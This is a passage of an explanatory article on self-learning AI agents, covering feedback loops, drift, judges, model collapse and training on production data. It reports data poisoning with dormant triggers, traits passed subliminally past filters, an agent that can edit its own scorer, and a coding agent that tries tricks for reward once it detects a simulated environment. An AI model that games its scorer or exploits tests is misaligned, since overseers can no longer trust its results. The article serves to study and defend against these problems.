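# Safe self-learning and drift monitoring for AI agents in enterprise use

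## What is a self-learning agent, and which parts of it can change?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. It needs other software, called tools, to do things like look up an order or issue a refund. An agent is a language model that uses tools to complete a task over several steps. It calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call, until it completes the task or stops without finishing. An ordinary agent changes only when a person edits it, whereas a self-learning agent changes as a result of its own completed work. A training process can adjust the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine its output. Alternatively, software, often a second language model, can rewrite the instructions, notes and tools around the model.

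The harness is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before every task), accumulated memory, libraries of skills and the control code that connects them. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) adds less visible parts, such as permissions, logs and the rules for shortening a conversation that has become too long for the model to read at once. In *Continual learning for AI agents*, Chase (2026) of LangChain, a company that sells tools for building agents, treats the "context" that belongs to one user, team or customer as a separate layer. This distinction matters in practice because a lesson stored for one customer reaches nobody else, but the wider sense of harness includes this context too. The agent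 is the model and harness together, so changing even one sentence of the system prompt produces, strictly speaking, a different agent.

### A refund agent

An online retailer's customer-service agent might look up orders, issue refunds and escalate difficult cases to human staff. This invented example closely resembles the retail setting of *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written company policy and can reach the order database only through tools.

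A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked. The agent verifies the customer's identity, fetches the order, reads the refund policy, refunds $60 and sends a confirmation. The full record of this work, including the inputs, model outputs, tool calls, results and outcome, is called the trajectory (also a trace or transcript). The outcome should be checked separately, because what the agent wrote can differ from what happened. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message says the flight is booked, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

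Code can check much of a refund ticket. Anthropic's guide gives an example much like the kettle case, in which code checks that the agent called the identity check, the refund was $100 or less, the ticket ended up marked as resolved, and the conversation took at most ten turns. Code cannot easily check whether the agent explained the resolution clearly, so companies use a judge, a model that scores an agent's work against a written rubric. Judges are flexible and can read far more tickets than people can, but their scores vary from run to run, and Anthropic advises calibrating them against human graders.

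### The loop

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) represents an agent as four components, θ = (M, mem, T, W), which stand for model, memory, tools and workflow. The last three belong to the harness.

| Component | In the refund agent | A change that learning might make |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights of the language model | Training makes an identity check the likelier first step |
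| Memory | Notes kept from past tickets | A new note on how to handle damaged goods |
| Tools | Order lookup, refund, escalation | A new function that works out the return deadline |
| Workflow | The order of steps and hand-offs | The policy check moves ahead of the refund |

Given a task, the agent produces a trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₖ), in which each s is a state of affairs and each a is an action. Feedback r then arrives, from the outside world or from the agent's own critique of its work. An update function f takes all three and returns new components:

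θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

The new components handle the next task, so over a series of tasks θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ). The designer picks f to maximize the sum of some utility u(τᵢ, rᵢ) over those tasks. The equation doesn't guarantee that θᵢ₊₁ is better than θᵢ, and the usefulness of u depends on what it measures.

In the kettle example, the first state s₀ is the customer's message together with any notes the agent has loaded. Action a₀ is the identity check, s₁ is the answer "verified", and so on until sₖ, a closed ticket with $60 paid. The customer's five-star rating is r. The function f is a second language model that reads the trajectory and the rating, then writes the note "For damaged goods, offer the refund at once; customers appreciate it." Only mem has changed; the model, tools and workflow are the same. When the next customer asks where a late parcel is, the agent loads the new note, interprets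 it too broadly, and offers a refund that the customer didn't request.

Every step in that story is defensible, since the refund was correct, the rating was honest, and the note fairly summarized one ticket. Shao and colleagues use a very similar case to illustrate what they call misevolution, which is harmful change that arises from an agent's own learning, without an attacker. In their case, a service agent comes to associate refunds with good ratings and starts offering refunds unprompted.

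Wei and colleagues set two conditions for such a loop. The system must use feedback from its own runs to construct or select revisions, and be able to keep doing so, and later runs must load the revisions it accepts. A system that only adds records to a log does not meet these conditions. They also distinguish "self-evolution", the process of updating, from "self-improvement", a gain established by comparison. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, make that comparison by running a frozen copy of the starting agent on the same stream of tasks and averaging the task-by-task difference in utility. An average above zero means that the learning agent did better than the frozen copy over the whole period of use, including its early mistakes.

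The bare loop applies every update. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add a gate to it. With the gate, f only proposes a change, and a check returns 1 to accept it or 0 to leave the agent as it was. The version in use is called the incumbent, and the version that might replace it is the candidate. For the refund agent, the gate could replay old tickets with the new note loaded, including late parcels and returns for which the policy forbids a refund. Wei and colleagues add a restriction: the candidate may revise its internal checks but not the final scorer, because an agent that can edit the scorer can raise its score without doing better work.

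### Learning in the weights and learning in the harness

The kettle note changed the harness. The retailer could instead have collected several thousand tickets and trained the model on them.

Harness learning is much faster than training the model's weights. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that does both. One failed conversation can produce a rule such as "verify a file path before reading" within seconds, and the rule applies from the next task on. Training takes minutes to hours and cannot start until enough trajectories have accumulated, so in practice weight updates come days or longer after the written rules.

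The gap in cost is even wider, though the best-known figures make changing the harness look better than it is. In *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025), a large model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, practised on 100 mathematics problems and wrote down what it had learned. Its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 67.9% to 73.3%, at a cost of about $18. The paper compares this with weight training that cost $10,000 or more, but that training was done on far smaller models. Among models of about 32 billion parameters, written lessons costing about $4 raised one model's score from 19.5% to 25.4%, while weight training costing $10,000 to $20,000 raised another's from 23.1% to between 33.3% and 59.8%. The two base models differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap in scores is large.

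Other results are mixed on how much harness edits can achieve without training. In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), an agent sorted Chinese criminal cases into 191 charges. Harness edits raised its score from 13.5% to 50.0% before progress stalled, and weight updates then raised it to 70.1%. Both improved scores are probably too high, because the system got feedback from the same test cases used for the final score. In results collected by Wei and colleagues, a better harness and a written skill raised the small model GPT-5.4-nano from 29.89% to 77.58% on a spreadsheet benchmark without training. A plausible explanation is that harness edits help more when the agent lacks a procedure or a check than when it has trouble making fine distinctions. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches by alternating prompt revision with weight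 training. This gave a higher estimated ceiling than training alone on all three main tasks (47.4% against 43.0% on predicting the output of code) and changed the weights less.

Changes to the harness are easier to inspect and undo than changes to the weights. An engineer can read the kettle note, see when it appeared and delete it. Weights are long lists of numbers, and finding out why two sets behave differently can take controlled experiments, as Wei and colleagues point out. A company can easily restore an old set of weights, but it cannot easily remove one bad lesson and keep the thousands of others from the same training run. The effects of a readable note can still be hard to predict, because every later task shares the harness, so a sentence written for broken kettles can also affect how the agent handles late parcels. Rolling back the harness or the weights also doesn't recover a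 refund that the agent has already paid.

Some companies cannot change their model's weights because they rent the model from a supplier. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found closed models in 17 of 20 deployments studied through interviews between April and November 2025. Fourteen of the 20 teams did no weight training. Teams complained that a trained model is brittle because the training has to start again when the supplier releases a new version. Automatic harness learning was also rare. In the accompanying survey, only 9% of deployed agents used software to optimise their prompts, and people wrote the prompts for most of the others, sometimes with a model's help. The samples are small, drawn from a network of willing participants, and more than a year old, but they suggest that much of the research on self-learning agents was well ahead of ordinary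 practice.

### One attempt, one piece of feedback

Most methods for training agents grew up in environments that a researcher can reset. The agent tries the same task many times, and the method learns from the differences. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning (training by reward), shows why this matters. It makes a group of attempts at one task and gives attempt i the advantage

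Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. If a group has only one attempt, its reward equals the mean, so the numerator is always zero and the model learns nothing from it.

The refund agent is in that position. It closes the kettle ticket once, and once it has paid the refund, the customer won't come back to rate four other ways of handling the same complaint. Other algorithms can learn from a single attempt, but they still face what Tan and colleagues call an exploration bottleneck, where feedback on one attempt may show that the result was poor without showing a better one. Positive feedback is limited in the same way, since a five-star rating for a refund doesn't show whether a replacement kettle would have pleased the customer as much.

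The limit also applies to written lessons. When the Youtu-Agent Team cut the number of attempts per problem from five to one, the AIME 2025 score rose from 67.9% to only 69.3%, instead of 73.3%, so about three quarters of the gain disappeared. Even one timely verdict per task is a generous assumption, and Tan and colleagues call their own protocol an idealised simplification. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed runs an agent for insurance approvals and learns of its errors only later, through financial losses or delays for patients.

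### Changes from inside the loop and from outside it

A self-learning agent can go wrong because the loop makes a change it should not, as with the kettle note. It can also go wrong when the loop does nothing, because something else has changed. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that computes response times from a company's server logs. A routine update renames a field in the logs, and the next day the agent starts to fail. The supplier of a hosted model can also change the model's weights or safety rules while its address stays the same, a risk that *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) examines as "behavioral drift".

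Drift, in the broad sense, is an unintended change over time in an agent's behaviour, quality or working conditions. Older work on machine learning used narrower terms. One is concept drift, which *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) defines as a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the correct outcomes. For example, a new returns policy can make a previously correct answer wrong. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues for a wider view, since a deployed system's model, document retrieval, tools or user feedback can also change. Some researchers instead use "drift" to mean that an agent strays from its task within a single run, as *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) does. This can happen even when the agent itself has not changed in months.

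A simple statistic from *RADE* (2026) makes the idea of changed behaviour concrete. Give the same requests to two consecutive versions of a system and record what each decides to do, for instance answer, abstain or escalate. The drift between them is the probability that the decisions differ:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

If the refund agent's new version decides 40 of 1,000 stored tickets differently, D is 0.04. All 40 changes may be improvements, so D doesn't show whether the new version is worse, but the engineer can read those 40 tickets to find out. D also doesn't count changes within the same type of decision, such as when the new version still grants a refund but for the wrong amount.

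Changes inside and outside the agent can affect each other. Suppose the parcel-tracking tool breaks for a week and returns blanks. The agent assumes the parcels are lost, refunds them, and gets good ratings from grateful customers. The learning loop then stores the lesson that a blank tracking page calls for a refund, and that lesson remains after someone repairs the tool.

Companies run such loops anyway because products, policies and customers' habits change, and a frozen agent repeats the same mistake every time the same ticket arrives, or has to redo the same long reasoning to avoid it. The gains can be considerable. On a simulated series of workdays, the full system of Xia and colleagues raised the accuracy of the model Kimi-K2.5 from 21.4% to 40.6%, about the same as the 41.1% scored by GPT-5.2, a stronger model that had not learned on the job. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a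 customer support pilot in the United States that fed annotations from live conversations back into training and shortened the time between model updates from months to weeks.

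## How does work done in production become training data?

Before a closed ticket can become a training example, the company has to establish that it is allowed to use the ticket, find out whether the agent handled it well, and, if not, produce a better version of the agent's work. These steps largely determine what the agent will learn.

### Logging, consent and personal data

To show where a task went wrong, a log must record much more than the user's question and the final answer. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes such a log at the chip company NVIDIA, for an assistant that answers employees' questions about topics such as holidays, benefits and IT. For each answer, the system stores the question, the search query it made from the question, the documents it found, the prompts, the model's reasoning and the time each step took. Employees' ratings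 go into a second database, and a job that runs every four hours joins the two. Engineers can then trace a bad rating to, for example, a wrong search query.

Much of this material is personal. A refund ticket, for example, holds the customer's name, address and anything else they mentioned. Customers who ask for a refund haven't thereby agreed to let the conversation train a model, so the company needs to record permission with each ticket and drop tickets without it before doing anything else. It should also remove personal details early, because models can memorise training text and repeat it to other people. But if the software blanks out every order number, the record no longer shows that the agent looked up the right order. Consistent placeholders avoid this by using the same invented number in the message and in the tool call. At NVIDIA, company policy restricted the storage of complete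 question-and-answer pairs, which Shukla and colleagues say limited their analysis.

### Random samples and mined failures

A model learns little from more examples of a task it already does correctly, such as looking up an order, so companies search their logs for failures. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, collects conversations that its judge scores low. But a collection of failures can't be used to measure how often the agent fails, and it includes only the kinds of failure that the search can find. Shopify therefore also has people score randomly chosen conversations.

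Suppose the refund agent closes 10,000 tickets a week and mishandles 300. The judge flags 200 tickets, of which 120 are real failures. Staff who read only the flagged tickets see a failure rate of 60% and miss the other 180 failures, which might all be polite, fluent answers that misstate the returns policy. A random sample of 500 tickets would contain about 15 failures, including about nine that the judge missed.

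If most of the training tickets are disputes, the agent may learn to treat ordinary customers as if they were disputing something. The training set should therefore also include some routine, well-handled tickets, even though the agent learns little from each one.

### Building the judge

Nobody can read 10,000 tickets a week, so a judge has to do most of the scoring. Shopify starts with a rubric that covers completeness, execution, response quality and safety, and describes what each score means. Two product experts then score the same 25 random conversations without seeing each other's scores. Raw agreement between them can mislead, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever they are reading. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

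κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the experts agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them passes a case. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Take these invented verdicts on 25 refund tickets:

| | Expert B passes | Expert B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert A passes** | 17 | 3 |
| **Expert A fails** | 3 | 2 |

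The experts agree on 19 of 25 tickets, so pₒ = 0.76. Each passes 80% of tickets, so by chance they would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. That gives pₑ = 0.68 and κ = 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25. If each expert had passed about half the tickets, the same 76% agreement would have given a κ of 0.52.

Shopify treats a kappa of around 0.2 as a sign that the rubric is ambiguous and the experts should meet and rewrite it. The rubric in the example scores only slightly higher, at 0.25, even though the experts agreed on 76% of cases. But kappa is unstable with only 25 cases. If one expert changed one disputed verdict to match the other's "fail", it would rise to 0.42. A sample this small can reveal a very poor rubric, but it can't distinguish a decent one from a good one.

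The experts' level of agreement also sets a realistic target for the judge. Some conversations are ambiguous, so Shopify aims for a judge that matches people about as well as they match each other. It asks annotators to explain their scores in writing, then adjusts the judge's instructions using GEPA and ACE, two methods in which a model revises a prompt based on written explanations.

A judge that agrees with the experts can still be measuring something customers don't care about. Shopify checks for this in two ways. It runs the judge on past A/B tests, in which different users got different versions of the product, to see whether the judge picks the version that did better with users. It also makes one behaviour worse on purpose and confirms that the matching score falls. If the refund agent stops trying to solve the customer's problem, the score for fulfilling the goal should drop while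 the score for politeness stays the same. The results of this second check are much easier to interpret when each judge covers one narrow thing.

NVIDIA's *Build Continuous Refining AI Agents with Data Flywheels* is a ready-made design for such loops, last updated in April 2026. It uses models as judges, so it needs no labelled data or human curation. The loop can run indefinitely as new traffic arrives, but nothing inside it will reveal when a judge is wrong.

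### Repairing failed conversations

Shopify runs its full loop on an agent that answers merchants' questions about their own shops, such as which products have almost sold out. The agent writes a query in GraphQL (a language for requesting data), runs it and explains the result. It handles up to 2,000 requests a minute.

When the judge scores a conversation low, a panel of large reasoning models critiques it, and an arbiter merges the critiques into a single instruction. The system inserts this hint just before the user's turn, replays the conversation from there, and has the judge score the new version. If the new version passes, it becomes a training example; if it fails, annotators at Toloka, a data-labelling company, correct the conversation by hand using the same rubric. Shopify then trains a smaller model to imitate the repaired conversations, including their reasoning, and trains it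 further with GRPO, using the judge's score as the reward. The repair pipeline runs daily, and each round of training uses all the accumulated data, partly to limit forgetting.

Every stage depends on the judge, which picks the failures, approves the repairs and supplies the reward. If it misses errors that the critics also miss, the model will be trained on bad repairs. Shopify doesn't say whether it removes the hint before training. It probably should, since otherwise the model learns to do well when given a hint, which merchants don't provide.

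The method suits an agent that mainly looks things up. Replaying the kettle ticket against live tools would issue the refund a second time, so a retailer would need to use a copy of the order database. The customer's later messages were replies to the old agent's, so they may make no sense after a different response.

Shopify reports that the trained model surpasses frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) on quality, but gives no number. It projects that serving the traffic could cost $27 million a year with a frontier model and about $1 million with its own smaller model, a 96% reduction. In a load test at 350 requests a minute, complete answers arrived in about 38% less time, and the first piece of output in about 19% less. This speedup came from compressing the system prompt from roughly 6,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) to about 1,500 learned ones, not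 from learning from production. The compression also reduced the number of processors needed for the same traffic by roughly 14%.

### Duplicates, provenance and the held-out set

A thousand customers may ask the same question after one late delivery. If all thousand tickets go into training, that week counts for far more than it should. Duplicates do more harm when one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set, because the model can then pass the test from memory. The company should remove duplicates before it splits the data, and keep all of one customer's tickets in the same set.

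Each surviving example needs a provenance record that lists the model and version that wrote the reply, the system prompt used, the judge that passed the reply, whether a person corrected it, and what permission covers it. Without these records, a company that discovers a faulty judge in June can't find the examples that the judge approved in May.

The held-out set is a collection of cases that must not influence training, even indirectly. If engineers use these cases to tune the judge, or the repair models see them while writing hints, the agent's score on them will rise for the wrong reason. The legal-charge experiment by Hebbar and colleagues had this flaw. A held-out set also becomes outdated as products and policies change, so it needs fresh random tickets from time to time, with the old ones kept for comparison.

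### What NVIDIA learned from 495 complaints

NVIDIA's assistant serves more than 30,000 employees, of whom about 800 use it in a given week. A router model sends each question to one of seven specialised components, and another step rephrases the question for the search engine. In the first three months employees gave 729 answers a thumbs-up and 495 a thumbs-down.

Shukla and colleagues traced 26 of the 495 complaints (5.25%) to routing. For example, the router sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the component for public holidays, when the answer was in the company's policies. They estimated that rephrasing errors caused another 3.2%, or about 16 complaints, extrapolating from 250 that they read by hand. In one, the system expanded "RESS", the real estate and site services team, into "Resource Planning team". The other 453 complaints (91.5%) had other causes, which the two fixes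 did not address.

A judge helped find the routing errors by flagging 140 cases, of which 32 (23%) were real. Shukla and colleagues report that the judge detected routing errors at a rate of 77%, but on these counts 77% is the share of its flags that were false alarms. (They also give two different counts of routing errors, 26 and 32.) A judge with this many false alarms is still useful if people check every flag, as they did here. If all 140 flags had gone directly into training, about three quarters of the "corrections" would have taught the router to make mistakes.

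For the router fix, the team added the 32 corrections to 729 existing examples and removed duplicates, which left 685 for training and testing. The old router, a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights), scored 96% on the test portion. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 14% untrained, 86% with a better prompt and 96% after training, and it answered in 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26. These results don't show that the new router avoids the old one's mistakes. The number of existing examples matches the number of thumbs-up, so they seem to be questions that the old router had handled well. They make up 95.8% of the 761 examples before duplicates were removed, and an unchanged router would almost inevitably score about 96% on such a set. The paper shows one repaired routing error but gives no separate score for the 32 corrections.

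For the rephrasing fix, the team started with even less data. It picked four corrected examples and had a very large model, Llama 3.1 405B, write 5,000 more in the same style. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on these scored 77.5%, against 73.8% for the old 70-billion-parameter one, and took 1.1 seconds instead of 1.9. The test questions came from the same synthetic batch, so the 3.7-point gain, 18 or 19 questions out of 500, shows that the small model learned to rephrase the way the large model does. Measuring how many real employees got better answers would require fresh, randomly chosen queries.

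### Feedback from an unrepresentative few

The assistant received about 2,000 distinct questions a week, or some 26,000 in three months, and users rated roughly one answer in twenty (1,224 ratings). Shukla and colleagues warn that people rate answers more readily when they are annoyed, though in their own data approvals outnumbered complaints. Either way, the 495 complaints, 40% of ratings, don't mean that 40% of all answers were bad.

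The direct remedy is to have people score a few hundred randomly chosen conversations. The company can then see which kinds of customers and problems the ratings leave out, and give those more weight. Indirect signals such as a repeated question or an abandoned session cover more people but are harder to interpret, since a customer who leaves may be satisfied or may have given up. Sampling the logs will still miss customers who stopped using the chat altogether.

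### Training on the model's own output

The agent wrote much of the text in a production dataset, and models that train on model-written text can deteriorate. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) named this deterioration "model collapse". When each generation of a model trains on the previous one's output, rare cases disappear first. Later, the output becomes uniform and bears little resemblance to the original data.

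Chance alone can start this. Suppose one refund ticket in 2,000 concerns a product recall, and the agent writes 1,000 example tickets to train its successor. The chance that none mentions a recall is (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000, or about 61%. If the successor trains only on those tickets, it can't pass on examples of recalls to later models, and the loss is permanent. Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect by training a small language model on encyclopedia text, having it write a replacement dataset of equal size, training the next model on that, and repeating the process. Quality fell over the generations, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original text in every round.

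Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that people rarely throw their old data away. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. Error on test stories rose when each round's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to it. For a simple linear model, they proved that error under replacement grows in proportion to the number of rounds n. Under accumulation, round i adds an error proportional to 1/i², so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first round's error, however many rounds are run. If the dataset grows at the same pace but contains only synthetic data, error still grows without limit, as log n, so volume alone doesn't explain the difference.

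Researchers still partly disagree about whether mixing real and synthetic data prevents model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) points to a theoretical result in which collapse persists despite mixing, and suggests that each round of training may need fresh real data. A production loop supplies such data, because customers write new messages every day and the order database records what happened. Only the agent's replies are model-written. A company that keeps its old human-written records and adds new ones trains under very different conditions from the experiments in which models collapsed, though training mostly on simulated customers would bring it closer to them.

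Filtering also helps, up to a point. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that repeatedly retrains on its own output after a verifier has removed the implausible part. In the paper's mathematical version, the truth is a set of numbers θ*, and the verifier has a slightly wrong estimate of it, θ_c. The verifier accepts a data point only if it lies near what θ_c predicts. Early rounds can improve the model because filtering removes random error, but in the long run the model converges on θ_c rather than θ*. A stricter filter changes only how fast this happens. In an image experiment, a model that had seen only 500 handwritten digits produced visibly sharper digits after retraining 40 times on its own filtered output, while the unfiltered version degenerated.

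If this carries over to agents, a judge-filtered loop is safe from collapse but slowly takes on the judge's errors. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports a compatible result from training on mathematics problems. With a fixed amount of filtered data per round, the model first improved and then got worse, while growing amounts gave better results. So the company has to keep checking the judge against people for as long as the loop runs. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list warning signs that are easy to track, such as fewer distinct phrases in the output and early losses on rare cases. A retailer could sensibly look for these signs among customers who write in less common languages, since *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that collapse affects such groups sooner and more severely.

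### Traits that filters miss

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model can pass on traits through training data without the visible traces that collapse leaves in text. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write only number sequences. They discarded every output that broke the strict number format and trained a fresh copy of the same underlying model on the rest. This "student" came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies passed in the same way, including through step-by-step mathematical reasoning that the researchers had filtered for correct and harmless content. Neither model-based classifiers nor the researchers' own reading of the data could reliably detect the trait.

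The shared starting point explains this. Cloud and colleagues proved that if teacher and student begin from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. The effect mostly disappeared when the base models differed. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, widens the condition slightly to include base models that behave alike. An agent that trains on its own replies automatically meets this condition. If the refund agent has become too eager to offer refunds, deleting every ticket that mentions a refund may not stop the next version from inheriting the habit.

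Ordinary prose can also pass traits from a teacher model to a student. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had teacher models that favored a particular animal paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, and discarded any paraphrases that changed the meaning. Students trained on the dolphin-favoring teacher's paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The gap was 18 points when the sentences were insults about dolphins. However, the effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested.

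A judge model can also pass on its preferences through the training data. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral model wrote number sequences, and a judge with a favourite animal only chose which ones to prefer. Training the neutral model on those choices shifted it towards the judge's favourite, though weakly for one of the three animals. The main set-up used the judge's internal probabilities rather than its written verdicts.

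It is uncertain how much of this would happen in a company's loop. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect vanishes when training adjusts all the weights. It appears with LoRA, a popular technique that needs less computing power because it trains only a small add-on to the weights, and only when the add-on is neither too small nor too large. The effect also depends on the system prompt. In one set-up, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in its training and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for an untrained model. If these findings hold, Shopify, which retrains all its model's weights, should be safer from this effect than NVIDIA, which used LoRA. But most deployed agents train and work under the same system prompt, and the effect is usually strongest under those conditions.

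The same dependence can cause a test to miss an inherited trait. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed the owl preference down ten generations of models, each trained only on its predecessor's numbers. The share of answers mentioning owls fell to 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% after ten. With the system prompt removed, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, yet a measurement of its internal activity still detected the trait on every question. A company should therefore test a new version with the exact system prompt it will have in production.

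Content filters do little to stop a model from passing on unwanted traits through the data it writes. Provenance records help more because they show which model wrote each example. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing that model directly for unwanted traits, though this works only for traits that somebody thinks to test for. Having a different base model write the data also removes much of the risk, but not all of it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that 25,000 preference pairs, carefully chosen from 740,000, can pass on a trait such as flattery even between different models.

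*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee et al., 2026) describes a way to find a trait without knowing in advance what it is. One teacher model writes datasets for several unrelated tasks, and researchers train a separate copy of the base model on each. The skills differ between tasks and so change the weights in different ways, while the trait changes them in nearly the same way each time. If Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S measures how the changes vary across tasks, then the direction S⁻¹Δ̄ reduces the influence of whatever varies and leaves mostly the trait. Engineers can amplify that direction to see what the trait is, or subtract it. The method suppressed hidden animal preferences with almost no loss of skill. It has not been tested on a subtler trait such as over-eager refunding, and it requires several training runs where a company would normally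 do one.

### Poisoned records

Anyone who can write to a customer-service agent can contribute to its training data, and some may do so with bad intent. Data poisoning means planting records that teach a model harmful behaviour, which often stays dormant until a particular phrase appears. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that training on more clean data did not protect models from a small number of bad records. About 250 poisoned documents compromised models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the kind of training that a production loop does.

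Random checks are likely to miss so few poisoned records. If a million records include 250 poisoned ones, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has about a 22% chance of seeing even one, and would still have to recognise it. Deduplication removes crude attacks that repeat the same text. Tracking which account each record came from helps more, because the company can then cap each account's share of the training data and remove every record from an account that later proves hostile. An attacker with many accounts can get around the cap. Held-out tests catch poisoning that makes the agent worse in general, but they will usually miss a dormant behaviour, because ordinary tickets don't contain the phrase that triggers it.

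## What happens when user reactions become the reward?

Shopify's training loop gets its reward from a judge, but other companies get theirs from users by recording which suggestions people accept, which edits they keep and when they complain. These reactions are plentiful and easy to collect, and they come from the people the agent is supposed to help. But people react only to what they notice, and usually within minutes, so a model can learn to get good reactions without doing good work.

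### From a keystroke to a change in the weights

Cursor is a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor turns this choice into a reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, showing the suggestion earns on average

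0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model trained on this reward learns to show nothing when acceptance is less likely than that.

The reward changes the weights through a method called policy gradient. The "policy" is the model, seen as a set of probabilities: πθ(a | s) is the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a in situation s. If R is the reward for one action and J is the average reward, then

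∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log πθ(a | s)]

The term ∇ log πθ(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make action a more likely. A positive reward moves them in that direction, and a negative reward moves them in the opposite one. The E stands for an average over many examples, which matters because a single reaction is mostly noise. For example, a programmer may reject a good suggestion because a phone call interrupted them.

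Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, which gives it many user reactions to average. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so almost all of the gain came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

A retailer could train its refund agent in the same way, with +1 for a thumbs-up, −1 for a complaint and 0 for silence. Someone has to choose these values, and scoring silence as 0 without enough thought can do a lot of damage.

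### Comparing four attempts at one task

Some tickets earn bad ratings however well the agent handles them, for instance when the courier has lost a birthday present. GRPO allows for this by comparing each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same ticket, then dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to avoid the second model that earlier methods needed to predict the expected reward.

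Suppose the refund agent tries the kettle ticket four times in a simulated shop, and a judge scores each attempt from 0 to 1. These scores are invented:

| Attempt | Score | Score minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds $60 and explains clearly | 1.0 | +0.5 | +1.21 |
| Refunds $60 with a curt message | 0.8 | +0.3 | +0.73 |
| Hands an easy case to human staff | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.73 |
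| Refuses the refund | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1.21 |

The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.41. Training makes the first two attempts more likely and the last two less likely. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. If the other three attempts had been perfect, the curt message would have had a negative advantage.

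Dividing by the standard deviation can make training push as hard on a trivial difference in wording as on the difference between a refund and a refusal. For example, four good attempts that score 0.905, 0.903, 0.897 and 0.895 get exactly the same advantages as the attempts in the table. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of the method that leaves out the division for this reason.

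Live customers don't provide such groups, so a loop that learns from their reactions has to compare each reward with another baseline, such as the average reward across many different requests. It then needs much more data to tell whether a high reward reflects good work or an easy task.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads and edits files and runs commands. Developers train such agents mainly in simulated environments, which can copy a programmer's computer quite well but can't copy the programmer. The model can also sometimes detect that the environment is fake. Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, says in the Sequoia Capital interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model then tries tricks to get more reward.

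In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor also trains on real use:

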